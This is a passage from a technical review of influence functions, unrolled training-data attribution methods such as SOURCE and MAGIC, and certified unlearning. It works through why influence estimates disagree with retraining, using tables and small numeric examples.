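| LeNet, MNIST | 7.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 0.001 | 23% |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1% |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 0.001 | 41% |
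| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.003 | 37% |
| Two-layer Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 8.3 | 39% |

For logistic regression, every gap was zero to three decimal places. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the Transformer, which was trained for only ten epochs, but it barely exceeded the warm-start gap. It was also the largest for VGG13 and ResNet-20 on MNIST, and roughly equal to the warm-start gap for two of the perceptrons. On CIFAR-10, it was smaller than the proximity gap for all four image classifiers. For the perceptron on MNIST, the spread of the non-convergence gap across the 20 removals was more than three times its average, so a few removals account for most of it.

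Training the MNIST perceptron for longer, up to 9,000 epochs, shrank the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced the overall disagreement. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing large parts of the data instead of single examples sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. With a large forget set, some errors would therefore remain even if training were finished.

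### What the correlations add

Bae and colleagues also compared the formula's predictions of test loss with three kinds of retraining on MNIST. These are the Pearson correlations.

| Model | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

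The −0.55 does not mean that the formula gets the effects backwards. The paper's appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. If each correlation rests on 20 removals, chance would produce a value beyond ±0.44 about once in 20 tries, so most of the figures for cold and warm starts are hard to distinguish from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is clear but weaker when only the order of the effects is compared, with a Spearman correlation of 0.52 for LeNet.

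Moving from warm start to PBRF closes both the proximity gap and the non-convergence gap. The proximity gap was tiny in the perceptron and AlexNet, so nearly all of the rise in correlation, from 0.22 to 0.98 in the perceptron and from 0.51 to 0.99 in AlexNet, comes from closing the non-convergence gap. For AlexNet, this gap is only about 1 per cent of the summed gaps but accounts for a large part of the missing correlation. Removing one training example changes the outputs so little that even slight differences between retraining runs can change how the examples' effects are ranked.

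Replacing the loss removes minibatch noise as well as the residual gradient. In ordinary retraining, individual examples have nonzero gradients that push the weights around from one minibatch to the next, whereas each divergence in the PBRF has a zero gradient at the trained weights. Bae and colleagues also computed the PBRF with a tenth of the original learning rate. Their figures for non-convergence therefore include some effects of noise and learning rate, and probably overstate the effect of the residual gradient.

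### Do training paths diverge?

Schioppa and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of the retraining. The formula assumes that giving an example slightly less weight changes the final parameters by a proportionally small amount. The researchers proved an upper bound on how far apart the parameters of two training runs can get when the runs have the same starting parameters and batch order but slightly different losses. The bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

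Experiments used BERT on a sentiment classification task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. When training continued from an intermediate checkpoint with extra weight on 16 training examples, the distance from the unaltered run grew exponentially in both networks. For BERT, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At a rate of 100, the distance doubles each time the summed learning rate increases by 0.007, which takes about 350 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002.

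In another experiment, Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of single training examples and tracked how well influence scores predicted the changes in test loss. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. They conclude that influence scores can predict the effects of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that full retraining is the wrong way to test them.

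They also used such short-range predictions to correct mistakes. When BERT made a mistake, they picked the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. This corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples from the same class. For the ResNet, the advantage was only about 2 per cent.

Diverging paths and unfinished training overlap in part as explanations. If the gap between two runs keeps growing exponentially, that suggests negative curvature or curvature above the stability limit. The formula's requirement on curvature then fails, even if the remaining gradient is small. Schioppa and colleagues started from intermediate checkpoints, so their results describe networks in the middle of training better than finished ones.

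### Noise in the retraining

Influence functions can also disagree with retraining because the retraining results are noisy. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible networks, since the initial weights and batch order are random. Removing an example shifts this distribution slightly, and a single retraining run measures the shift poorly.

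If the true effects of removing different examples had a standard deviation one tenth that of the results of repeated runs on the same data, even a method that predicted every true effect perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with single retraining runs. Measuring an effect of one tenth of the run-to-run standard deviation at twice its standard error would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

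The linear datamodeling score reduces this problem by removing half the data and averaging over several runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that it still measures only the effect on the average. In one of their regression examples, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

Some of this noise comes from unfinished training, because at a constant learning rate the weights keep moving after the loss has levelled off. But different random starts can also lead to different minima, so training each run to convergence would not remove all of the noise. Basu and colleagues started every ImageNet retraining run from the same trained weights, because this takes less compute than starting from scratch, and the results still varied widely.

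### Better solvers

Wang and colleagues improved the formula's results without any further training. One standard way to apply the inverse matrix is to sum a long series, as Koh and Liang did. The sum approaches the exact answer but may need thousands of steps, and stopping early, after J steps of size α, acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ). With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the extra damping is 0.1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, this shrinks the estimate to about 1 per cent of its proper size.

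EKFAC is a faster method, which Grosse and colleagues used for their large language models. It simplifies the calculation layer by layer, and this causes an error that extra computing time cannot remove. Wang and colleagues used EKFAC to speed up the series, which then usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

With the improved solver, the linear datamodeling score was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the influence scores from several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain over EKFAC was for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged influence scores reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.25 with EKFAC and 0.6 with the improved solver. A better solver does not bring a network closer to a minimum, so unfinished training cannot explain this difference.

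Bae and colleagues found almost no solver error, but they ran the series for 5,000 to 10,000 steps on small networks. Approximations that use less compute introduce more error. Wang and colleagues also found that restricting the calculation to directions of high curvature lowered the score, so the directions of low curvature carry useful information. Training is also slowest in those directions, so the effects of a poor solver are hard to tell apart from those of stopping early.

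One deliberately unfinished network was trained for only three epochs on FashionMNIST, with random labels on 30 per cent of the images. It differs from the ordinary FashionMNIST network in both labels and training time, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of convergence.

One kind of failure gets worse as training progresses. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) examines using influence scores to predict the effect of changing some training labels. The formula scales each prediction by the network's remaining error on that example. Once the network fits its training data, the formula therefore predicts that changing a label would have no effect, although retraining on the new label could have a large one. If a classifier gives the recorded class a probability of 0.99, the prediction contains a factor of 0.01. The prediction is also the same whichever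 new class one chooses.

### Tests on large language models

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every training document, so most tests on these models check whether the formula finds the examples one would expect to matter. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples into the fine-tuning data and checked whether the training example with the highest influence on a harmful answer was also harmful.

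For Llama 2, the three influence methods were right at least 92.5 per cent of the time when half of the data was harmful, but at most 7.3 per cent of the time when only 8 per cent was harmful. Comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts was right 97.7 per cent of the time. The influence methods also usually did worse when the task was to match test examples with training examples of the same class, or to find examples that an attacker had planted.

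Li and colleagues name uncertain convergence as one of three causes of the failure, along with poor approximation of the inverse Hessian and a mismatch between changes in weights and changes in behaviour. To examine convergence, they calculated influence scores at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed poor and unstable as the loss levelled off, although it should have improved if stopping too early were the main problem. But the weights kept moving away from their starting values even after the loss had settled, so the later checkpoints were not necessarily close to a stationary point.

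In these tests, the solver is a more likely cause of failure than unfinished training. The series method gave almost the same results as ignoring the Hessian. On a task about emotions, for example, the two scored 27.2 and 26.7 per cent for Llama 2. Li and colleagues attribute this to damping, which can outweigh the Hessian in most directions. If so, we can learn little from the tests about how an accurate influence formula would perform, whether or not the model is at a minimum.

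The argument about behaviour is weaker. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the weights of Llama 2 equally far, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This shows that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, but the influence formula also uses the direction of the change.

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more controlled test in November 2026. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, to ensure that the removed sentences had made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed set.

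The proportion reached 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars", but it was at most 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35 per cent for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn the reflexive pattern. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

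K-FAC, a close relative of EKFAC, gave the best results for all four grammatical patterns, and ignoring curvature gave the worst results overall. The approximation method therefore mattered even with the same trained weights. Sindlinger and colleagues did not vary how close a given model was to convergence. Their models differed in how much text they were trained on, but also in the data itself and sometimes in network size. They used a single random seed, so noise is another possible cause of the misses.

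### How large is the share?

The most direct evidence comes from Bae and colleagues, who found that non-convergence accounted for between 1 and 50 per cent of the summed gaps. For the Transformer and the two deepest image classifiers on MNIST, it was about two fifths. Since these figures include some noise, a cautious estimate is that the residual gradient causes a substantial minority of the mismatch with cold-start retraining in small networks. Even if training reached an exact minimum, retraining from scratch could end at a different one, and damping would still limit how far the weights move.

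No existing test measures how much of the failure comes from unfinished training in large language models. The tests vary the solver, the data and the model, but none compares the same model at several distances from a stationary point with everything else fixed. A good test would train one network until the gradient of the full loss reached several chosen values, use an accurate solver each time, and compare the predictions with averages over many retraining runs. Until someone does this, a low score for a language model is not evidence that unfinished training caused it.

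How much of the failure comes from unfinished training also depends on what the influence scores are used for. For ranking training examples, a better solver or an average over several networks may help more than further training. Edits are also affected by errors common to all examples, which correlations don't measure, so unfinished training probably matters more for edits than the correlations suggest.

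## Can the record of training replace the missing minimum?

Developers can record a network's starting weights, the sequence of batches and the learning rate at each step, even if training never reaches a minimum. With this record, one can calculate how the final weights would have differed if an example had been missing from its batches. This calculation is called unrolling because it differentiates through the training steps one after another.

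### Following a change through training

An ordinary training step takes a batch of B examples and computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ/B) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ).

Multiply the gradient of one example z by 1 − ε wherever z appears. At ε = 0 this is the run that took place, and at ε = 1 it is a run of the same length in which z has no effect. Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to ε at ε = 0. Differentiating the training step gives

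rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + (ηₜ/B) ∇ℓ(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch, and the last term is present only if the batch contains z. The starting weights do not depend on z, so r₀ = 0. Each use of z adds a nudge, and every later step multiplies that nudge by its own matrix I − ηH. After T steps, r_T is the sum of all the nudges as they arrive at the end, and θ_T + r_T estimates the weights of the run without z.

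The derivation needs only the chain rule. It doesn't set a gradient to zero, so it still holds when a residual gradient remains. It doesn't invert a Hessian either, so it allows directions with zero or negative curvature, which have a multiplier of 1 or more. Both runs stop after the same number of steps, so the difference between them doesn't combine the effect of removing z with the effect of finishing the training. However, each step must be differentiable, and extrapolating linearly to ε = 1 is still an approximation.

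Unrolling also accounts for when the network saw an example. Suppose we train on the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 again, but on one number per step, using each number once. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves θ halfway to the current number. Training starts at θ = 0, and the numbers other than 8 stay in the order 2, 6, 0, 4.

| Position of the 8 | Final θ | Final θ without the 8 | Actual effect | Unrolling | Influence formula |
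|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.125 | 2.875 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.975 |
| Last | 5.4375 | 2.875 | −2.5625 | −2.5625 | −0.5125 |

When the 8 comes first, it moves θ from 0 to 4. Skipping it therefore changes θ by −4, and each of the next four steps halves that change, leaving −0.25. When the 8 comes last, no later step shrinks the change. Unrolling is exact here because the loss is quadratic and each number appears only once. Skipping the 8 has ten times more effect when it comes last, but the influence formula predicts a smaller effect for that run. This is because the final step has just moved θ towards 8, so the 8 has a smaller gradient at the end.

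The drawback is the amount of storage and computation required. To find how every training example affected one test result, a program starts from the gradient of that result and works backwards through the run, so it needs the weights from every step. A model with 124 million weights takes up about half a gigabyte, so saving a copy at each of a million steps would take 500 terabytes. Each backward step also requires computing a product with the Hessian.

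Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the recursion can instead run forwards, updating r alongside the weights during training, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the length of the run. But each r is as large as the model and covers only one example or group, which someone has to choose before training starts.

### Summarising the run in a few checkpoints

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network anyone had unrolled exactly by then had 300,000 weights. The paper proposes an approximation, SOURCE, that needs only a handful of saved checkpoints.

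They first average over the random order of the batches, so the exact steps at which z appeared no longer matter. They then divide the run into segments, typically three, for the early, middle and late parts of training. Within a segment of K steps, they treat the learning rate η, the average Hessian and the average gradient of z as constant, and estimate the last two from the checkpoints. They also treat the Hessians and gradients at different steps as statistically independent.

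Under these assumptions, the nudges within a segment form a geometric series. In a direction with curvature σ, z receives a nudge of η/N times its gradient at each step on average, and each later step multiplies the nudge by 1 − ησ. The sum over K steps is the gradient divided by N, times

(1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ)/σ ≈ (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

In the influence formula, the corresponding factor is 1/σ. Suppose η = 0.1 and K = 100.

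| Curvature σ | Influence formula, 1/σ | SOURCE | Influence formula with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 10.5 | 11.1 |

At a curvature of 10, training has run long enough to settle, and the two factors agree. At 0.01, the influence formula gives the shift that unlimited training would produce, which is more than ten times the shift after 100 steps. With no curvature, the nudges add up to ηK = 10. In a run ten times as long, the SOURCE factor at a curvature of 0.01 would rise from 9.5 to about 63, still below its limit of 100.

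The last column shows that SOURCE behaves much like the influence formula with damping of 1/(ηK). This means users can calculate the damping from the learning rate and the length of training, and it should be stronger when training is shorter. Earlier users of the formula had to choose the damping by trial and error.

In a direction of curvature σ, a later segment of training multiplies the displacement left by earlier segments by exp(−ηKσ). With the same η and K, almost none of the displacement remains at a curvature of 10, while 90 per cent remains at 0.01. Early examples therefore have a lasting effect mainly in directions of low curvature. The exponential is a poor approximation at the edge of stability, where each step multiplies the displacement by about −1, so it keeps changing sign instead of decaying.

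Averaging over a segment also helps with examples that the finished network fits perfectly. Their influence scores are close to zero at the end of training, but their gradients were larger earlier, and the averages in SOURCE include those earlier values.

In practice, Bae and colleagues replace the Hessian with an EKFAC approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix, partly because negative eigenvalues can make the exponential numerically unstable. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence calculation. Averaging the weights within each segment reduces this to three times as much with three segments. Wang and colleagues showed that their more accurate solver also works inside SOURCE, though it needs a few hundred extra iterations.

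### Tests on unfinished and two-stage models

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks with between 560,000 and 120 million weights. When training had nearly converged, SOURCE usually had a higher linear datamodeling score than influence functions and three other methods. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

They then deliberately stopped training early in two set-ups, the three-epoch FashionMNIST one from the last section and a similar one where a network predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. In both, 30 per cent of the labels or target values were random. Influence functions scored lower than TracIn, a simpler method that they had beaten in the earlier tests. TracIn multiplies the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the test result at several checkpoints, scales each product by the learning rate and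 adds them up. It ignores how later training steps change the effect of a nudge. SOURCE had the highest score on both tasks, and its scores from a single training run usually beat the other methods' averages over ten runs.

This test probably overstates how much the record of training contributes. Bae and colleagues ran influence functions with damping of only 0.00000001. For the FashionMNIST network, their own rule would give about 0.035, assuming the same batch size and momentum as in the longer run. Influence functions might have done considerably better with that damping, but the paper does not report such a test. The shorter FashionMNIST run also used a different learning rate and weight decay from the longer one. Linear models, which have a convex loss, provide better evidence that unfinished training matters. SOURCE also beat influence functions on those that had not fully converged.

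Two-stage training is a harder case for the influence formula, because the final weights need not be a minimum of the first stage's loss even if both stages ran to completion. In the one-weight example from an earlier section, the model reaches θ = 4 on the five numbers, then trains briefly on 10 and 12 and stops at θ = 7. The second stage pulls θ towards 11, the mean of 10 and 12, and reduces its distance from 11 from 7 to 4, so four sevenths of any earlier shift in θ remains. The next table compares two estimates of the effect of removing a first-stage number. The first multiplies the influence formula's estimate at θ = 4 by four sevenths. The second merges all seven numbers into one dataset and applies the formula at θ = 7.

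| Number removed | Actual change in final θ | Estimate carried through stage two | Influence formula on merged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.57 | +0.46 | +1.00 |
| 6 | −0.29 | −0.23 | +0.14 |
| 8 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.14 |

The carried estimates are all four fifths of the right size, and this shortfall is the straight-line error from the first section. Merging the data gives the wrong sign for the 6, because 6 was above the weight after the first stage but is below it after the second.

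Bae and colleagues made the same comparison on real networks trained in two stages. One network learned handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then digits rotated by 30 degrees. Another, already pretrained, learned to recognise objects in cartoons, photographs and sketches, then in art paintings. Each method had to predict how removing first-stage examples would change the final network's results on second-stage images. SOURCE used one segment for each stage, whereas the influence method had to merge the stages, and SOURCE performed strongly in both cases.

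For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they also deleted the training examples that a method scored as most helpful, then retrained the network to see whether it now got the test example wrong. Deletions chosen using SOURCE were more effective than those chosen using the other methods, and the gap was larger for the unfinished and two-stage networks.

### When do unrolling and the influence formula agree?

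As K grows, the SOURCE factor approaches 1/σ wherever the curvature is positive, so unrolling and the influence formula should agree after enough training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025 without assuming that the loss is convex. If the weights converge to a local minimum, the unrolled response approaches the influence formula plus a component in the Hessian's flat directions. The formula uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian where it has curvature and ignores the flat directions. The flat component depends on the path training took and may never converge.

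The theorem does not cover saddles. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain informally that if training converges to a saddle, the response diverges, because the final weights become sensitive to the slightest change in the loss. The SOURCE factor also grows exponentially with K when σ is negative.

Real training breaks several of the theorem's assumptions:

- **Learning rates.** They must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A constant rate breaks the second condition, and repeated tenfold cuts at equal intervals break the first.
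- **Bounded weights.** The weights and the response must stay within bounds. Cross-entropy without weight decay can push the weights outwards forever.
- **Flat directions.** The gradient of z must have no component along them. If it does, the nudges there keep adding up.
- **Curvature.** Every eigenvalue at a minimum must be either exactly zero or at least some fixed distance from zero, which rules out curvatures that get arbitrarily small.
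- **Convergence.** Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps must converge quickly enough.

The loss must also be smooth, which excludes networks with ReLU activations. Even if a training setup meets all the conditions, the theorem describes only the limit of endless training and gives no estimate of how close a finite run gets to that limit.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the prediction on a small network trained on the concrete data. The correlation between the unrolled and influence predictions rose during training and reached about 0.9, with better agreement at lower learning rates. The flat part mattered little because the gradients of the network's outputs had only a tiny component in the flat directions. This agreement between the two calculations doesn't show that either one matches the result of retraining.

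### Near-exact unrolling

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly, without the averages used in SOURCE. It uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which stores checkpoints and recalculates the weights between them. The number of stored checkpoints grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In practice, computing the derivative takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

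They also fix the starting weights and the order of the batches, so that retraining on the same data always produces the same network. This removes the noise that makes ordinary retraining tests hard to interpret. When they removed a random 1 per cent of a ResNet-9's CIFAR-10 training data, the predicted and actual test losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also about the right size, which an edit would need. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because the linear estimate was extrapolated further from the original run.

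The method requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must change the derivative only slightly. If the effect of reducing the weight by 2 per cent is far from twice the effect of reducing it by 1 per cent, a straight line cannot predict the effect of removing the example. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot trace the effects of data used in those first steps.

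Over a long training run, the derivative can also grow too large for the computer to store. Lee and colleagues measured growth of at least 0.4 per cent per step, which makes the derivative about 10⁵³ times larger over their run of 30,518 steps. Standard 32-bit numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. In the smaller model, with 86 million weights, 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative on its way back through the training steps made every score finite, but the linear datamodeling scores of two runs were only 0.22 and 0.17, neither clearly different from zero.

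Shorter stretches worked much better. In a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues continued training from four different checkpoints for 100 steps each and traced only those steps. The scores were between 0.86 and 0.99. With 400 steps in the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08, although the batch size had changed too. They also found that the ranking of individual training texts did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, where the correlations were at most 0.09. Such a ranking describes one run, so it is useful for editing that particular model but is a poor guide to what a text usually contributes.

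The record also has to include the optimiser. Earlier unrolling methods assumed plain gradient descent even when the model had been trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Removing an example changes those averages as well as the weights. Deng and colleagues (2026) added the averages to the recursion. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of leaving an example out of one step rose from 0.37 to 0.73. For a Llama model with a billion weights, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. They also derived a way to estimate the remaining error without retraining. The estimate's correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so users can use it to identify scores they shouldn't trust.

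MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test result, so tracing 1,000 results would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by passing weighted mixtures of test results backwards and estimating the individual results from them. They report better estimates than existing methods give with the same number of passes, on a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights.

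### When only the final model exists

Someone who downloads a model's weights usually has no checkpoints or batch order, and without them the past effect of an example may be impossible to recover. In the one-number-per-step example, the run that used the 8 first ended at θ = 3.125, and skipping the 8 would have changed the result by −0.25. A run that started at θ = −74 and used the 8 last would also end at 3.125, but skipping the 8 would change that result by −4.875. No calculation that uses only the final weight and the data can give both answers.

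One alternative is to measure how an example would affect the model if training continued. Wei and colleagues do this, as described earlier, by continuing training with and without the example and comparing the results.

The unrolling recursion can also start from the final weights. If further training lasts K steps at a learning rate of η and the gradient and curvature stay roughly constant, the SOURCE factor describes the difference between the two continued runs. The damped influence formula then approximates a short period of further training, and choosing the damping amounts to choosing how long that period lasts. This is an inference from the derivation, and it explains why we cannot determine the right damping from the final model alone.

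*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) assumes that the network's outputs stay nearly linear in its weights throughout training. The influence calculation can then use one unknown for each output on each training example instead of one for each weight. With 1,000 examples and ten outputs, there are 10,000 unknowns whether the network has a million weights or a billion. The system of equations also gets smaller as the forget set grows.

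This reduces the computation but still requires a minimum. Sun and Valaee linearise the model around a set of weights and add a penalty on the squared distance from them. The penalty gives the simplified loss a unique minimum, which they assume training found. If training stopped early, the residual gradient causes the same error as before. A linear model with a convex loss also has no negative curvature, whereas Cai and colleagues found negative curvature in the language models they measured.

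### From predicting a removal to carrying one out

Most of these studies use unrolling to predict what a model would do without certain data; they do not change the model itself. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations. Ilyas and Engstrom mention "near-perfect unlearning" only as an application they hope for.

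Mlodozeniec and colleagues come closest to actually removing data. They add the unrolled response to the trained weights, which gives an approximate sample of the networks that retraining without the chosen data would produce. On the concrete data, the edited networks' outputs were closer to those of retrained networks than the original networks' outputs were, both on average and in how they varied between runs. This is encouraging, but they used a small regression network and did not test whether someone could still extract the removed data.

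For a single removal request, exact unrolling also has little advantage over retraining. If the request comes after training, running the recursion forwards means repeating the whole run with an extra Hessian product at each step. Retraining without the forget set takes less computation and gives the exact result. The backward version takes as much computation as three to five training runs and gives the effect on one test result instead of a new set of weights. Unrolling could save work if developers knew in advance which groups of data they might have to remove, such as a licensed collection, and updated a response for each group during training. Each response would need as much memory as the model's weights.

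SOURCE is more practical because it computes a change in the weights from a few checkpoints. To use it for unlearning, one would add up the average gradients of the forget set in each segment, apply the SOURCE factors and add the result to the final weights. For a model trained in several stages, this would also estimate how much of the forget set's effect had survived the later stages. Bae and colleagues multiplied the predicted weight change by the gradient of a test result and compared the outcome with retraining, but they did not test an edit to the weights.

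An edit has to meet a higher standard than these predictions. A method can predict the average test loss well and still leave an error in the weights that affects the model's answers to other questions, including those an attacker might choose. The tests of MAGIC removed random examples, whereas a real forget set often consists of similar ones, such as one person's records. The effects of removing similar examples may add up and move the weights further from the original run, where a linear estimate is less accurate. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the model first saw the forget set avoids this estimate, but the developers must have kept such a checkpoint and must repeat all the training after it.

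## Can data removal still be guaranteed?

Retraining without the forget set removes its influence completely. Methods that use less compute leave some error in the weights, and a company that has promised to delete someone's records may want proof that this error reveals nothing about those records. Certified unlearning aims to provide that proof. Its definition comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without revealing whether any particular person is in the data.

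Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, F the forget set and U the unlearning method. A and U both make random choices, so each produces a distribution of possible weights. The method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible weights,

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, anything one could check about the weights is almost as likely to be true of the unlearned model as of a retrained one. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows for rare exceptions.

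Suppose someone receives one of the two models at random and has to guess which it is. If δ is negligible, they will be right at most 73 per cent of the time at ε = 1 and at most 99.995 per cent at ε = 10. With δ = 1, any two models satisfy the definition, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

Getting close to the retrained weights does not guarantee removal. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which each training example has its own weight, which is zero unless that example was in the data. If unlearning reduces a removed example's weight from 5 to 0.001, the result is very close to retraining, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the example was in the data.

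Certified methods therefore add random noise. If the unlearned and retrained weights are at most a distance Δ apart, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to every weight of both models, with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), for ε up to 1.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8Δ. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector is about 4,800 times as long as Δ, the distance it hides, so a certificate is useful only if Δ is tiny.

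### Newton removal

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear models with a convex loss and weight decay. During training, they add a random term bᵀθ to the loss, where b is a secret vector of Gaussian noise, and they train to the exact minimum θ*. To remove an example z, they compute

θ⁻ = θ* + H_R⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*),

where H_R is the Hessian of the summed loss on the retained data, and ∇ℓ includes the example's share of the weight-decay penalty. If the loss is quadratic, this step lands on the retained data's minimum. Otherwise the curvature changes along the way, and a small gradient u is left over. For n training examples and weight decay of strength λ, they prove that the length of u is at most

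4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C limits the gradient of any one example's error and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is ¼.

The secret vector b is random noise that masks this leftover gradient, u. The weights θ⁻ exactly minimize the retained loss with the term (b − u)ᵀθ instead of bᵀθ. If the standard deviation of the noise is large compared with ‖u‖, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so someone who sees the weights can learn almost nothing about whether they came from a removal or from retraining. The required standard deviation is c‖u‖/ε, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). Each removal adds to the leftover gradient, and once the total is too large for the noise to mask, the owner has to retrain.

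This works well for linear models. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a frozen network trained on public images. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, but in exchange the model could support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1. Each removal took about half a second, while retraining took two minutes. In a test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped digits used up more of the noise budget than removing typical ones.

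### What happens if training stopped early?

The update uses only the gradient of the removed example. Let R be the summed error on the retained examples and F the summed error on the forget set. If training stopped at θˢ with a residual gradient g, then

∇R + ∇F = Ng,

because g is the average over all N examples. The update moves the weights by H_R⁻¹∇F. On a quadratic loss, a move δ changes the retained gradient by H_Rδ, so the new retained gradient is

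∇R + H_R H_R⁻¹ ∇F = ∇R + ∇F = Ng.

The entire residual gradient is still there after the update. At a minimum, g is zero and the removal is exact.

In the five-number example stopped at θ = 3, the gradients of the five errors add up to −5. Removing the 8 moves θ to 1.75, where the gradients of the other four errors also add up to −5. Removing the 0 instead of the 8 moves θ to 3.75, where the sum is again −5.

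The noise must therefore grow in proportion to the distance from convergence. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, hiding a leftover gradient of 5 requires a b with a standard deviation of about 22. In the five-number loss, a typical b of that size shifts the minimum by 4.4, more than the mean of the data.

Guo and colleagues use the same reasoning for repeated removals, where the leftover gradient from earlier removals carries over to the next. They also note that their proof can cover approximate minima if an error term is added. This term is small for a well-trained linear model but might be large for a network.

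The alternative is a full Newton step on the retained data, −H_R⁻¹∇R, which removes the residual gradient if the loss is quadratic and curves upwards. But computing ∇R requires keeping all the retained data and processing it once. For an image classifier trained for 50 epochs, that is about 2 per cent of the gradient computations in training. For a language model trained on each document only once, it takes about as much computation as retraining. The step also finishes the training, so the result should be compared with a fully trained model rather than one that stopped equally early.

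### A certificate for deep networks

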